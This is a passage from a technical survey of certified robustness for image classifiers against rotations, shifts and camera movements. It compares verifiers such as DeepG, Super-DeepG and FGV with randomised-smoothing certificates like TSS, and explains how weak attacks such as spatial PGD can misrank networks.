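Random shifts made the network much more robust, as the second column shows. Adding PGD examples reduced the attack's success by only three points but raised the certified share by 30 points. Balunović and colleagues explain that the verifier treats the bounds on a transformed picture like pixel noise, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify. Pixel-norm training can therefore help with geometric proofs even though it offers little protection against shifts on its own.

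Another approach is to train the network so that even simple interval bounds suffice. Certified geometric training (CGT) does this for a verifier called FGV, which divides the range of transformations into many small pieces and processes them on a graphics processor. According to Cohen and colleagues, FGV certified 94.2 per cent of 10,000 MNIST pictures for rotations of up to 30° on a CGT network, taking 0.002 seconds per picture. On CIFAR-10, it split the 20° range into 100,000 pieces, each 0.0002° wide, and certified 63.2 per cent of pictures for rotations of up to 10°. The network's accuracy without rotation was 80.47 per cent.

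FGV does much worse on networks without this training. On DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, it certified 23 per cent of pictures with pieces 0.00002° wide, and making the pieces ten times smaller did not help. In exact arithmetic, FGV should eventually certify every picture with a clearly positive margin as the pieces shrink, so rounding may be the cause. The smallest pieces are only about twice as wide as the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 10.

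### Bounding each operation separately

Semantify-NN, an earlier tool, turns the transformation into extra layers at the front of the network. These layers take the angle or shift as input, so existing verifiers can treat a range of angles as they would a range of pixel values. However, the verifier has to bound each sine, cosine, maximum and absolute value in the formulas separately.

Bounding each operation separately loses the connections between their results. If a point 10 pixels to the right of the centre is rotated by up to 30°, its horizontal position is between 8.66 and 10 and its vertical position between 0 and 5. Treated separately, these ranges allow the point (10, 5), which is 11.2 pixels from the centre, although rotation keeps the point 10 pixels away.

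Balunović and colleagues tested how much precision is lost by bounding each operation separately. For shifts of up to 0.25, separate linear bounds certified 14 per cent of images, while DeepG, which bounds the whole transformation at once, certified 90 per cent. Cohen and colleagues left Semantify-NN out of their experiments because earlier results showed it was less precise than DeepG and slower than FGV.

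### Bounds with a bend

A straight line fits poorly when a pixel darkens and then brightens again. Suppose a black pixel lies between two white ones, and the row moves by t pixels, where t ranges from 0 to 2. At one position, the brightness falls from 1 to 0 and then returns to 1. Any single line below this curve must be at or below 0 in the middle. Two lines, 1 − t and t − 1, follow the curve exactly if the verifier uses whichever is higher at each t. Using both lines instead of one halves the area between the lower and upper bounds.

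Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, use such bounds. For the lower bound, they split the range of transformations into parts and fit one line to the samples in each part, keeping every line below the samples from the whole range. They then correct the bound with a branch-and-bound search like DeepG's. The highest of the lower lines and the lowest of the upper lines enclose a convex set, which an exact solver can handle in a single run. In the example, a second line doesn't tighten the upper bound, because the bound must still connect the two white ends. Even with many lines, the bounds can't get tighter than the smallest convex set around the curve.

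The benefit depends on the network and the size of the pieces. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, with each range treated as a single piece, using two lines raised the share of certified pictures from 20 to 48 per cent for rotations of up to 10°. For one range of translations, the share rose from 0 to 32 per cent. These tests used 50 pictures and took over 17 minutes per picture on average.

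When Batten and colleagues split the range into smaller pieces, the advantage of two-line bounds nearly disappeared. For rotations of up to 2° with shear on CIFAR-10, DeepG had certified 54.2 per cent of correctly labelled pictures. With the exact solver, single-line bounds certified 65.0 per cent and two-line bounds 66.0 per cent. Most of the improvement over DeepG therefore came from the tighter network verifier. A pixel's curve is almost straight over a short range, so a second line improves the bound only slightly.

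### Super-DeepG

Cohen and colleagues published Super-DeepG in April 2026. It produces the same kind of linear bounds as DeepG but replaces the two slow steps with calculations that a graphics processor can do for all pixels at once. The best line below a set of samples must touch at least one of them, because otherwise moving it up would give a tighter bound. Super-DeepG therefore finds the best line through each sample and keeps the best one, without a linear programming solver.

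For the correction, it divides each piece into equal cells from the start instead of splitting them one by one. To keep the error within a tolerance ε, the number of cells must be at least

N = L · width / (2ε).

On the MNIST images, the brightness of the fastest-changing pixel could change by up to 29 times its full range per radian, or about half the range per degree. At that rate, a piece 1° wide with a tolerance of 0.001 needs about 250 cells. Ten samples per pixel were enough for the first step, and more brought no significant gain.

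Several methods have results for the same MNIST network with rotations of up to 30°. The network correctly labels 98 of the 100 unrotated test pictures. The certified figures below are shares of all 100 pictures.

| Method | Width of each piece | Certified | Time per picture | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.0025° | 70% | 2.8 s | Graphics |
| DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.4 s | Ordinary |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 0.13 s | Graphics |
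| Two-line bounds, exact solver | 6° | 91% | 28.3 s | Ordinary |
| DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.7 s | Ordinary |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 s | Graphics |

The certified shares can be compared directly, but the times cannot, because the two methods ran on different hardware. Super-DeepG was up to 526 times as fast as DeepG in these experiments, and its new calculations account for only part of that. Narrower pieces raised the certified share more than better bounds did, and they are practical now that each piece takes so little time. With pieces of 1°, both versions of DeepG certify every picture that the network labels correctly before rotation. The network's robust accuracy on these pictures over this range of rotations is therefore exactly 98 per cent.

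Other comparisons need more care because Balunović and colleagues and Batten and colleagues give some results as shares of correctly labelled pictures, while Cohen and colleagues count all test pictures. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°, Super-DeepG certified 65 per cent of DeepG's hundred pictures in 1.9 seconds each, and FGV certified 63.2 per cent of 10,000 pictures on its own CGT network. With a hundred pictures, the sampling error alone is about five percentage points, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

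### Interpolation and padding as part of the proof

The slope limit L in the proof depends on the interpolation formula, which determines how fast a pixel can change. With bilinear interpolation, the brightness curve has no single slope at its corners, but Batten and colleagues prove that the steepest slope elsewhere on the curve is still a valid Lipschitz constant. The verifier therefore calculates the slopes in every square of four pixels that the sampling point might cross and uses the steepest, whether rising or falling. If the brightness rises by 40 levels per pixel in one square and falls by 30 in the next, L is 40.

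The certificate covers only pictures made with the same interpolation formula. In the white pixel example, a half-pixel shift gives both pixels a value of 0.5 under bilinear interpolation. A common form of bicubic interpolation gives them about 0.56, which is outside the proven bounds, though the network may still label the picture correctly. DeepG's method could handle bicubic interpolation with new slope limits. Nearest-neighbour sampling makes pixel values jump, so they have no Lipschitz constant, and VeriVis's complete enumeration is better suited to this sampling.

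The padding matters too, because it supplies the pixels from outside the original picture. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, certified a CIFAR-10 network for small sideways turns of the camera. For turns of up to 2.5°, they certified 34 per cent of pictures with black padding and 42 per cent with mirrored padding. For turns of up to 5°, the figures were 7 and 9 per cent.

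Software rotates an image by interpolating between its existing pixels, while a rotated camera records new light from the scene, including whatever was just outside the frame. A certificate for software rotation is therefore only indirect evidence of robustness to a tilted camera, however tight the bounds are.

### Camera movements

Durand and colleagues extended the piecewise linear method to perspective changes in May 2026. They assume the camera looks at a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a transformation that keeps straight lines straight but can make parallel lines converge.

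Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, and let f be its focal length in pixels. The pixel at a horizontal distance s from the centre of the new picture then takes its value from the horizontal position

s₀ = f · (f sin ψ + s cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − s sin ψ)

in the old one. Unlike the formulas for ordinary rotations and shifts, this has a denominator that can reach zero, where the slope would be infinite and the proof would break down. In the experiments, this happens only for turns of 72° or more, far beyond the tested range, so the slope limit remains valid.

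The experiments used networks from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, and 100 images per dataset. They covered angles up to 5° and distances up to 1 metre.

| Camera movement | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 5% | 10% |
| Yaw (turning sideways) | 25% | 7% |
| Forward | 50% | 21% |
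| Sideways | 73% | 83% |
| Vertical | 53% | 24% |

Durand and colleagues certified nothing for any of the six movements on networks for German traffic signs. They interpret the low figures as weaknesses in the networks, but some of the weakness may be in the proofs. The verifier ran out of time in 178 of the traffic-sign cases. On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76 per cent for rotations of up to 1° to zero for rotations of up to 10°. They note that larger ranges are harder to enclose and that verifiers usually split them for this reason.

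Another test used a network that decides whether a runway is visible and was not trained to be robust. Only 16 per cent of the pictures could be certified for movements of up to 10 centimetres, and 1 per cent for rotations of up to 1°.

### Controllers that act on what they see

In a control system, an error in one picture can affect all the pictures that follow. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) applies DeepG's bounds to networks that steer simulated machines using camera images. One of these machines, Acrobot, is an arm with two joints. Its two segments move differently, so a single rotation of the whole picture can't describe its motion.

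They therefore divide the scene into objects and use DeepG to bound the pixels of each one separately. Each object also has a mask α, which is 1 where the object covers the background and 0 elsewhere. For one object Y₁ in front of a background Y₀, the picture is

Y = (1 − α)·Y₀ + α·Y₁.

A verifier called CROWN propagates the bounds through this formula and then through the control network. This gives a range of possible actions, which the equations of motion convert into a range of possible next positions. Repeating the process gives bounds for later steps.

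The controllers were six-layer fully connected networks, and the colour pictures measured up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the picture took 4.3 seconds for a simple pendulum and 26.2 seconds for Acrobot. The bounds remained useful for several time steps but widened with each step. The method also requires exact equations of motion and a known way to divide the picture into objects, so it suits simulations better than real cameras.

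### Cost and network size

Each additional parameter multiplies the number of pieces a verifier has to check. Certifying rotations of up to 30° either way in 1° pieces requires 60 pieces. Adding horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 3 pixels either way, in 0.2-pixel pieces, would raise the number to 60 × 30 × 30, or 54,000. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG took about 0.1 seconds per piece for rotation alone, so 54,000 pieces would take about an hour and a half per image even if adding shifts didn't increase the time per piece.

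Each piece would in fact take longer, because Super-DeepG divides it into N^d cells for every pixel, where d is the number of parameters. With N = 250, that is 250 cells for one parameter, 62,500 for two and about 15.6 million for three. Wider pieces or fewer cells would save time but loosen the bounds. This is why the published certificates cover either one or two parameters over a fairly wide range or several over a narrow one. None of these studies certifies the combination of 30° rotations and 3-pixel shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used to attack CIFAR-10 networks.

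Network size is the other limit. In 2019, Balunović and colleagues certified two residual networks on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 2°. One had 312,000 units and 83.8 per cent accuracy without rotation, and DeepG certified 91.1 per cent of the correctly labelled pictures in an average of 528 seconds each. The other had 558,000 units and took 1,652 seconds per picture. Computing the pixel bounds took 25 seconds on average, so faster pixel bounds alone would have saved little time on networks this large.

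Among the networks whose layers Cohen and colleagues describe, the largest has seven layers and about 820,000 units, counted from the layer sizes. It classifies TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. They certified 13.0 per cent of 10,000 pictures for rotations of up to 5°, taking 1.28 seconds per picture. The network was trained with CGT and had only 26.01 per cent accuracy on unrotated pictures. A competition network without geometric training classified 59 of 100 unrotated pictures correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18, taking 3.73 seconds per picture.

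As of 2026, deterministic proofs therefore reach networks with several hundred thousand units and images 64 pixels wide, but near these limits certified accuracy is far below ordinary accuracy. None of these experiments cover classifiers for full-size ImageNet images, for which the practical alternative is a certificate that holds only with a stated probability.

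## Certificates from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a single prediction with a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the picture. The winning label's share of the votes gives a minimum rotation an attacker would need to change the majority. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on full-size ImageNet pictures. *TSS* certified about 30 per cent of these for rotations of up to 30°. The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the network on its own, and holds only with a stated probability.

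### From votes to a range of angles

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019, for random noise added to the pixels. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended it to angles and shifts. Suppose for now that rotating a picture by one angle and then by another is the same as rotating it once by their sum. The defender draws random angles from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, rotates the picture by each angle and counts the labels. If the winning label has a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up has p_B, no rotation smaller than

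r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the majority. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A, the defender can also use the simpler limit

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

which is positive only if the winner has more than half the votes.

On the invented loss curve with its narrow peak at 21°, the network is wrong between about 17.5° and 24.5° and right at every other angle. With σ = 10°, 3.3 per cent of the random angles fall in that band, so the vote share is 0.967. Φ⁻¹(0.967) is 1.84, which gives a certified range of 18.4° in either direction. In practice, the defender has to estimate the share from a sample. If 967 of 1,000 copies get the right label, the true share is at least about 0.946 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which reduces the range to about 16°.

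Although 18° is within the 18.4° range, the network alone is wrong at that angle. The majority vote is correct at 18° and even at 21°, where it holds because only 27 per cent of the random copies fall in the band.

### Why peaks in the loss do not invalidate the bound

The proof involves no search for the worst angle. If an attacker rotates the picture by γ, the random angles spread around γ instead of 0. The winning label loses the most votes if the network gives it at every angle below some threshold and never above. For the share to be p_A before the attack, this threshold must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The share after the attack is then

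Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − γ/σ),

which stays above one half until γ reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A). No other pattern of right and wrong angles with the same p_A can lose more votes. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains for pixel noise, these limits depend only on the vote share and the size of the change, whatever the network's architecture.

The vote share can therefore change by at most about 0.4/σ per degree, or 4 percentage points per degree when σ is 10°. This bound is a Lipschitz constant for the vote share. It comes from the shape of the normal distribution, so nobody has to calculate one for the network, and it holds however many peaks, corners and flat regions the network's loss has. Errors over a wide range of angles lower the vote share and shrink the certified range, while errors in a narrow band have little effect.

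Randomised smoothing gives a fragile network a small certified range or none at all. A certificate can be false only if the sample of votes is unrepresentative, and the defender sets the probability of that in advance.

### Two rotations do not add up

Interpolation breaks the assumption that two successive rotations equal one rotation by the sum of their angles. Shifts have the same problem. In the row of black pixels with one white pixel of value 1, a half-pixel shift gives two pixels of 0.5, and a second half-pixel shift gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A single whole-pixel shift would give 0, 1 and 0. The Euclidean distance between the two results is 0.61.

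Rotation has the same problem. A picture rotated twice by 15° looks very similar to one rotated once by 30°, but *TSS* shows that their pixels differ. Rotating a picture by 15° and then back by 15° doesn't restore the original either. When the defender rotates an attacked picture again, the result is no longer a single rotation of the original, so the basic proof fails.

Voting can improve robustness even without a proof. Fischer and colleagues attacked networks with the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30°. Under this attack, voting raised accuracy from 26 to 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 56 to 76 per cent on ImageNet. But they chose the rotations to fool the original network, so an attack aimed at the vote might lower its accuracy further.

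For shifts, *TSS* avoids interpolation by rounding to whole pixels, and it fills the empty edge with a reflection of the picture. Two successive shifts are then equivalent to a single shift by their sum, so the basic formula applies. *TSS* certified 80.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures for shifts of up to 20 pixels and 50.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures for shifts of up to 100 pixels. There are only 1,257 whole-pixel shifts within 20 pixels, so an evaluator could also test them one by one.

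### Bounding the interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues repair the proof by bounding the interpolation error, which is the difference between a picture rotated twice and one rotated once by the sum of the angles. They look for a number E that the Euclidean length of this difference rarely exceeds. Then they make the classifier insensitive to changes of that size with a second vote inside the first. For each randomly rotated copy, they add Gaussian noise to the pixels many times and take the most common label. The formula for r also applies to pixel noise, with distances in pixel values instead of degrees. If the inner vote's certified distance is at least E, an interpolation error no larger than E can't change its label, and the proof for angles works again.

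On CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues used E = 0.55 and pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, so about 97 per cent of the noisy copies must receive the same label. The single white pixel above produces an error of 0.61, which already exceeds E. To reduce the error, they blur each picture before classification and black out everything outside a central circle. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) reports that the average interpolation error for rescaled CIFAR-10 pictures was also too large for Gaussian smoothing to handle with satisfactory accuracy.

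The nested votes take a lot of computation. Certifying one CIFAR-10 picture with 50 rotations and 15,000 noisy copies of each required 750,000 evaluations and took about 90 seconds. Using 200 rotations took nearly six minutes but raised certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30° from 19 to 25 per cent. More rotations help because they reduce statistical uncertainty. At the settings used, a 30° certificate allows only about one dissenting vote in 50, but about 18 in 200.

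A higher limit E holds for more pictures but lowers certified accuracy. On ImageNet, a limit of 0.95 held for at least 75 per cent of pictures and gave 12 per cent certified accuracy at 30°, while a limit of 1.35 held for at least 99 per cent and gave 6 per cent. Fischer and colleagues also calculated a separate limit for each test picture. These limits were usually lower, and with 200 rotations they raised certified accuracy to 16 per cent.

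A sound value of E must hold for every angle the attacker might choose. Fischer and colleagues checked this with interval arithmetic on the smaller datasets, but this was too slow for ImageNet, so they used the largest error at ten random angles instead. Formally, the ImageNet certificates therefore hold only against random attacks, such as worst-of-10.

### Sampling the range of angles

*TSS* avoids double rotation by using a vote over pixel noise alone. For rotations, the proof has three steps:

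1. Choose closely spaced angles across the allowed range and rotate the original picture once by each.
2. At each angle, take a vote over noisy copies and use the formula to find how far the pixels can change before the majority does. Call the smallest of these distances R.
3. Prove that the picture at any other angle in the range is within a distance M of one of the sampled pictures. If every vote is correct and M is less than R, the picture is certified.

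The third step doesn't involve the network. Let g(α) be the squared distance between the picture at angle α and a sampled picture. *TSS* calculates g at many finer angles. It also derives a Lipschitz constant L for g from the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels and their distances from the centre. Between two of the finer angles, c and d, the squared distance is then at most

[g(c) + g(d)]/2 + L · (d − c).

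One reported setting for CIFAR-10 uses 556 sampled angles, with 200 finer points between each neighbouring pair. The network has to classify noisy pictures only at the 556 angles. The distance calculation, which needs less computation, covers about 111,000 angles and took less than two seconds per picture. It doesn't depend on the network, so an evaluator can reuse the result for other classifiers.

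Voting takes longer. *TSS* allows up to 10,000 noisy copies per angle, but it moves to the next angle as soon as R is clearly large enough and stops certifying a picture if any angle fails. Certification usually takes less than 200 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and between about 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

### Other ways to restore addition

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate the transformation. This surrogate network encodes the angle and the picture separately, adds the two codes and turns the sum back into a picture. Because the codes add, much of the effect of two successive rotations adds too. Random noise in the code covers the rest. With standard deviations σ₁ for the angle noise and σ₂ for the code noise, the certified range is

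R = [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)] / (2M), where M² = 1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂².

D measures how far the surrogate departs from exact addition. If D is zero, the formula reduces to the basic one. If the two terms in M² are equal, the range is 29 per cent smaller than the basic formula gives. Hao and colleagues then reduce the range further to allow for the difference between the surrogate's images and real rotated ones, so the certificate also depends on a reliable upper limit on that difference.

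The method is more general than *TSS* but slightly weaker for rotation. It also certified 39.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures against rotational blur, which no other method in the comparison could handle.

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) adds the random angle to the attacker's angle before interpolation. If the attacker chooses 12° and the random draw is −5°, the software rotates the original once by 7°, so the angles add exactly and the basic formula holds. This suits a system in which the attacker can set the angle but the software still has the original picture. If somebody has already rotated the picture before the software receives it, the method is unsuitable because the software can't undo the first interpolation.

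### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows the share of test images that each method certified for rotations of up to 10° or 30° in either direction. A dash means the comparison used here gives no figure.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10° | CIFAR-10, 30° | ImageNet, 10° | ImageNet, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues, separate limit for each picture | 37% | 22% | 29% (random attacks only) | 16% (random attacks only) |
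| *TSS* | 70.6% | 63.6% | – | 30.4% |
| Hao and colleagues | 65.6% | – | – | – |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 91.8% | – | 39% | – |

Alfarra and colleagues point out that their attacker differs from the one in the other studies, so their higher figures don't show that their method is better. Among the other three, *TSS* has the strongest results for rotation. In the *TSS* comparison, DeepG certified 62.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 10° but 10.6 per cent at 30°. The methods also use different networks and training, so the proofs don't fully explain the gaps between their results.

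The *TSS* study also attacked its smoothed classifiers with random transformations and PGD. For rotations of up to 30° on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 69.2 per cent, so true robust accuracy on the 500 test images was very probably between 63.6 and 69.2 per cent. An ordinary network had 21.4 per cent accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, the corresponding range for the smoothed classifier was 30.4 to 37.8 per cent. The ordinary ImageNet network had 37.0 per cent accuracy under attack, but it had no certificate, so its true robust accuracy could be much lower.

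On ImageNet, this guarantee came at a high price in ordinary accuracy, which was 46.2 per cent for the smoothed classifier and 74.4 per cent for the ordinary network. The amount of noise matters a good deal:

| Standard deviation of pixel noise | Accuracy without rotation | Certified for rotations up to 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

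The certified distance R is often too small to cover the gaps between sampled angles if there is too little noise, but the network cannot recognise the pictures if there is too much. Fischer and colleagues likewise concluded that the network's robustness limited their results more than image size did. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups the pictures into ten classes, they certified 50 per cent at 30°, compared with 6 per cent on the full ImageNet at the same setting.

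### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers the vote, including the noise and any preparation of the picture, such as the black border outside a circle. A company that certifies the vote but uses the network's single predictions has no guarantee for those predictions. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, also distinguishes a model from the smoothed classifier built from it. Smoothing an existing network usually requires further training, because networks tend to perform poorly on noisy pictures unless their training included noise, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains.

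The failure probability usually applies to each picture separately. *TSS* sets it at 0.1 per cent, so the expected number of false certificates among 500 pictures is at most 0.5, which hardly affects certified accuracy. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 39 per cent, which matters more if someone relies on the certificate for a particular picture.

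Many certificates also start from an unaltered test picture, which a deployed classifier may never receive. This makes little difference with pixel noise, because a certificate around the altered picture can cover the original, but rotating an interpolated picture back doesn't recover the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore developed a stricter method for rotations, which calculates limits on every pixel of any original that could have produced the received picture. On MNIST pictures that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, the vote was right 82 per cent of the time, and in 81 per cent of cases they could certify that the original would get the same label. The method took about 25 seconds per picture, and their main results for it cover only MNIST.

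The computation required is still a problem in newer systems. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual number of noisy samples as tens or hundreds of thousands per input. Using fewer samples increases the statistical uncertainty, which reduces the certified range.

### Noise based on similar pictures

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, November 2026) proposed basing the noise on the data instead of on a named transformation. The method finds the 500 training pictures closest to the input, calculates the directions in which these pictures vary most and adds more noise in those directions. The certificate covers an ellipsoid around the input that is longest in the same directions.

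The method was tested on 100 photographs of faces, with a network that decides whether the person is smiling. At a noise scale of 0.5, certified accuracy was 92 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary pixel noise. These figures don't describe robustness to the same changes, because the same noise scale produces regions of different shapes and sizes in the two methods. The method's region is an ellipsoid that extends in at most 500 directions, far fewer than the number of pixel values in a photograph, so a picture rotated by 10° will almost always lie outside it.

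### Rotation and shift together

Rotations combined with shifts are harder to certify than rotations alone. Fischer and colleagues note that such combinations are often not additive, even without interpolation, because the order matters. Wang and colleagues cite the inability to combine geometric transformations as a reason for using global search instead. *TSS* does certify 26.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures against rotations of up to 30° combined with brightness changes of up to 20 per cent.

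In principle, *TSS* could sample angles and shifts together, but 556 values for each of three parameters would give about 172 million combinations, each needing its own vote. Alfarra and colleagues can certify combined transformations with less computation, though only for a system that still has the original picture.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) covers combinations of transformations that add up or follow a similar exact rule, such as whole-pixel shifts, blur and brightness, but not interpolated rotation. For ImageNet shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, it reports 49 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 28 per cent for *TSS*. But *TSS* itself reports 50.0 per cent for all shifts of up to 100 pixels, a range that includes all of those. The difference between the two *TSS* figures must come from the networks, the noise or other settings, so the comparison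 doesn't show which proof is tighter.

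## How a weak attack distorts robustness claims

A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. It also misses more failures on some classifiers than on others, so it can put them in the wrong order. Published results show both problems with gradient attacks on rotation angle and translation.

### Reversed rankings

In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the network trained on pixel-norm examples was slightly more accurate than the standard one under spatial PGD (81.23 against 79.84 per cent) but far less accurate under grid search (1.20 against 26.02 per cent). On CIFAR-10, the standard network was 29 points more accurate under spatial PGD, but the pixel-trained one was 3 points more accurate under grid search. Someone who relied on the gradient attack would wrongly conclude that pixel training helps a little on MNIST and does great harm on CIFAR-10.

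To see how this happens, let c be a network's accuracy without an attack, b the share of pictures that some allowed transformation breaks, and r the fraction of those breakable pictures that the attack finds. Then

attacked accuracy = c − r·b.

An attack ranks networks reliably if r is close to 1 for all of them. The table gives estimates of b from the grid. Its last two rows are for networks that Yang and colleagues trained on a mix of original pictures and spatial PGD examples. For one of these networks, they also used the ALP penalty for unstable outputs.

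| Network | Breakable (b) | Found by spatial PGD (r) | Accuracy, spatial PGD | Accuracy, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 73.3% | 27% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, pixel-norm examples | 97.5% | 18% | 81.23% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 89.8% | 33% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-norm examples | 74.2% | 63% | 33.24% | 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 27.9% | 12% | 88.84% | 64.26% |
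| CIFAR-10, ALP penalty | 12.0% | 13% | 88.15% | 77.72% |

In the first four rows, the rankings reverse because r differs between the networks. On MNIST, most of the hidden weakness is to shifts. A grid of shifts alone lowered accuracy to 34.13 per cent for the pixel-trained network and 89.80 per cent for the standard network. A grid of rotations alone left the two networks with about equal accuracy.

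In the last two rows, r is almost the same but so small that the attacked figure mostly reflects ordinary accuracy, which was 92.19 per cent without the penalty and 89.70 per cent with it. The penalty lowers ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points, with no gain in robustness under spatial PGD but a gain of 13 points under the grid. The 0.7-point gap under spatial PGD is only about twice its standard error, so it is close to a tie. On CIFAR-100, spatial PGD ranked the same two kinds of training correctly but shrank the gap between them from 19 points to one.

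Spatial PGD usually ranks networks in the same order as the grid. The full results of Engstrom and colleagues allow 22 comparisons between two networks on the same dataset. Spatial PGD ranks the networks differently from the grid in five of them, and worst-of-10 does so in only one. Two of the five concern the practical choice of whether to train on transformations from exactly the attacker's range or from a wider one. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, training on the narrower range appears slightly better under the gradient attack, while training on the wider range appears better under the grid.

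Random attacks can mislead in the same way if they use too few draws. *TSS* compares an ordinary ImageNet network with a smoothed classifier for rotations of up to 30°. With 10 random draws per picture, the ordinary network was more accurate, at 47.8 per cent against 40.2 per cent. Under the strongest of three attacks with 100 starts, the smoothed classifier was more accurate, at 37.8 per cent against 37.0 per cent, a difference of four pictures out of 500.

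### Accuracy that rises under attack

The ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on random transformations had 65.96 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures and 66.05 per cent under spatial PGD. True robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unaltered pictures, because the allowed transformations include leaving the picture as it is.

The attack starts from a random transformation, and this network labelled randomly transformed pictures more accurately (68.60 per cent) than untransformed ones (65.96 per cent). The 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, which was not enough to bring it below the accuracy on untransformed pictures. Some pictures that the network mislabelled without any transformation therefore counted as robust. The grid avoids this error because it includes the untransformed picture. Any other attack can avoid it too, if the evaluator counts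 a picture as broken whenever the network mislabels the untransformed version or any transformation tried during the attack.

The "PGD" attack in *TSS* has a related weakness, and despite its name it doesn't use gradients. From each starting angle, it tries one step up and one step down, each a tenth of the range, moves to whichever gives the higher loss, and repeats this ten times. It checks the label only at the end point. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 30°, the attack left accuracy at 25.2 per cent with ten starts and about 200 evaluations. Trying 100 random angles, which takes half as many evaluations, left it at 21.6 per cent. With 100 starts, the "PGD" attack still left it at 23.2 per cent. *TSS* suggests that raising the loss may lead the search into a region where the network's label is right.

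### A bracket from attack to proof

An attack and a proof together give an upper and a lower bound on robust accuracy only if both concern the same classifier. Wang and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10° include 76.4 per cent accuracy under the *TSS* attacks, 74.8 per cent under a grid of 2,000 angles and 70.6 per cent certified by *TSS*. If these figures all come from the same classifier, its true robust accuracy lies between 70.6 and 74.8 per cent.

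The *TSS* figures do belong together, since the attack and the certificate used the same smoothed classifier and the same 500 pictures:

| Outcome | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certified for every rotation up to 10° | 353 | 70.6% |
| Neither certified nor broken | 29 | 5.8% |
| Right without rotation, broken by the attack | 34 | 6.8% |
| Wrong without rotation | 84 | 16.8% |

The true figure for these images is therefore between 70.6 and 76.4 per cent, with a small chance of error from a false certificate. As an estimate for the whole CIFAR-10 test set, each bound has a sampling error of about two points.

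It is unclear which classifier the grid figure describes. Wang and colleagues used the pretrained models and test pictures from *TSS*, but they don't say whether they attacked the full smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of each picture, or only the network inside it. They measured 84 per cent accuracy without rotation, whereas *TSS* reports 83.2 per cent. Their tool, GeoRobust, made 244 queries in about 0.7 seconds per picture, or 3 milliseconds per query, which leaves little time for a vote over thousands of copies. Both details suggest that they attacked the network alone. If so, the grid's 74.8 per cent is an upper bound for a different classifier, and the safe bracket remains 70.6 to 76.4 per cent. If they attacked the vote, the bracket narrows to 70.6–74.8 per cent (353 to 374 pictures).

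GeoRobust's own "verified" figure of 74.8 per cent cannot serve as the lower end either, because it rests on estimated slopes. The same comparison gives 62.5 per cent for DeepG, which is a sound certificate but applies only to DeepG's own network.

Some entries in the comparison are upper bounds, not measurements. Semantify-NN's developers had published only an average certified angle, which was 46.24° on MNIST. With that average, at most 46.24/50 of the pictures, or 92.48 per cent, can have a certified angle of 50° or more. *TSS* therefore lists "≤ 92.48%", and Wang and colleagues repeat it. The share Semantify-NN actually certified may be much lower.

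### How recent studies report robustness

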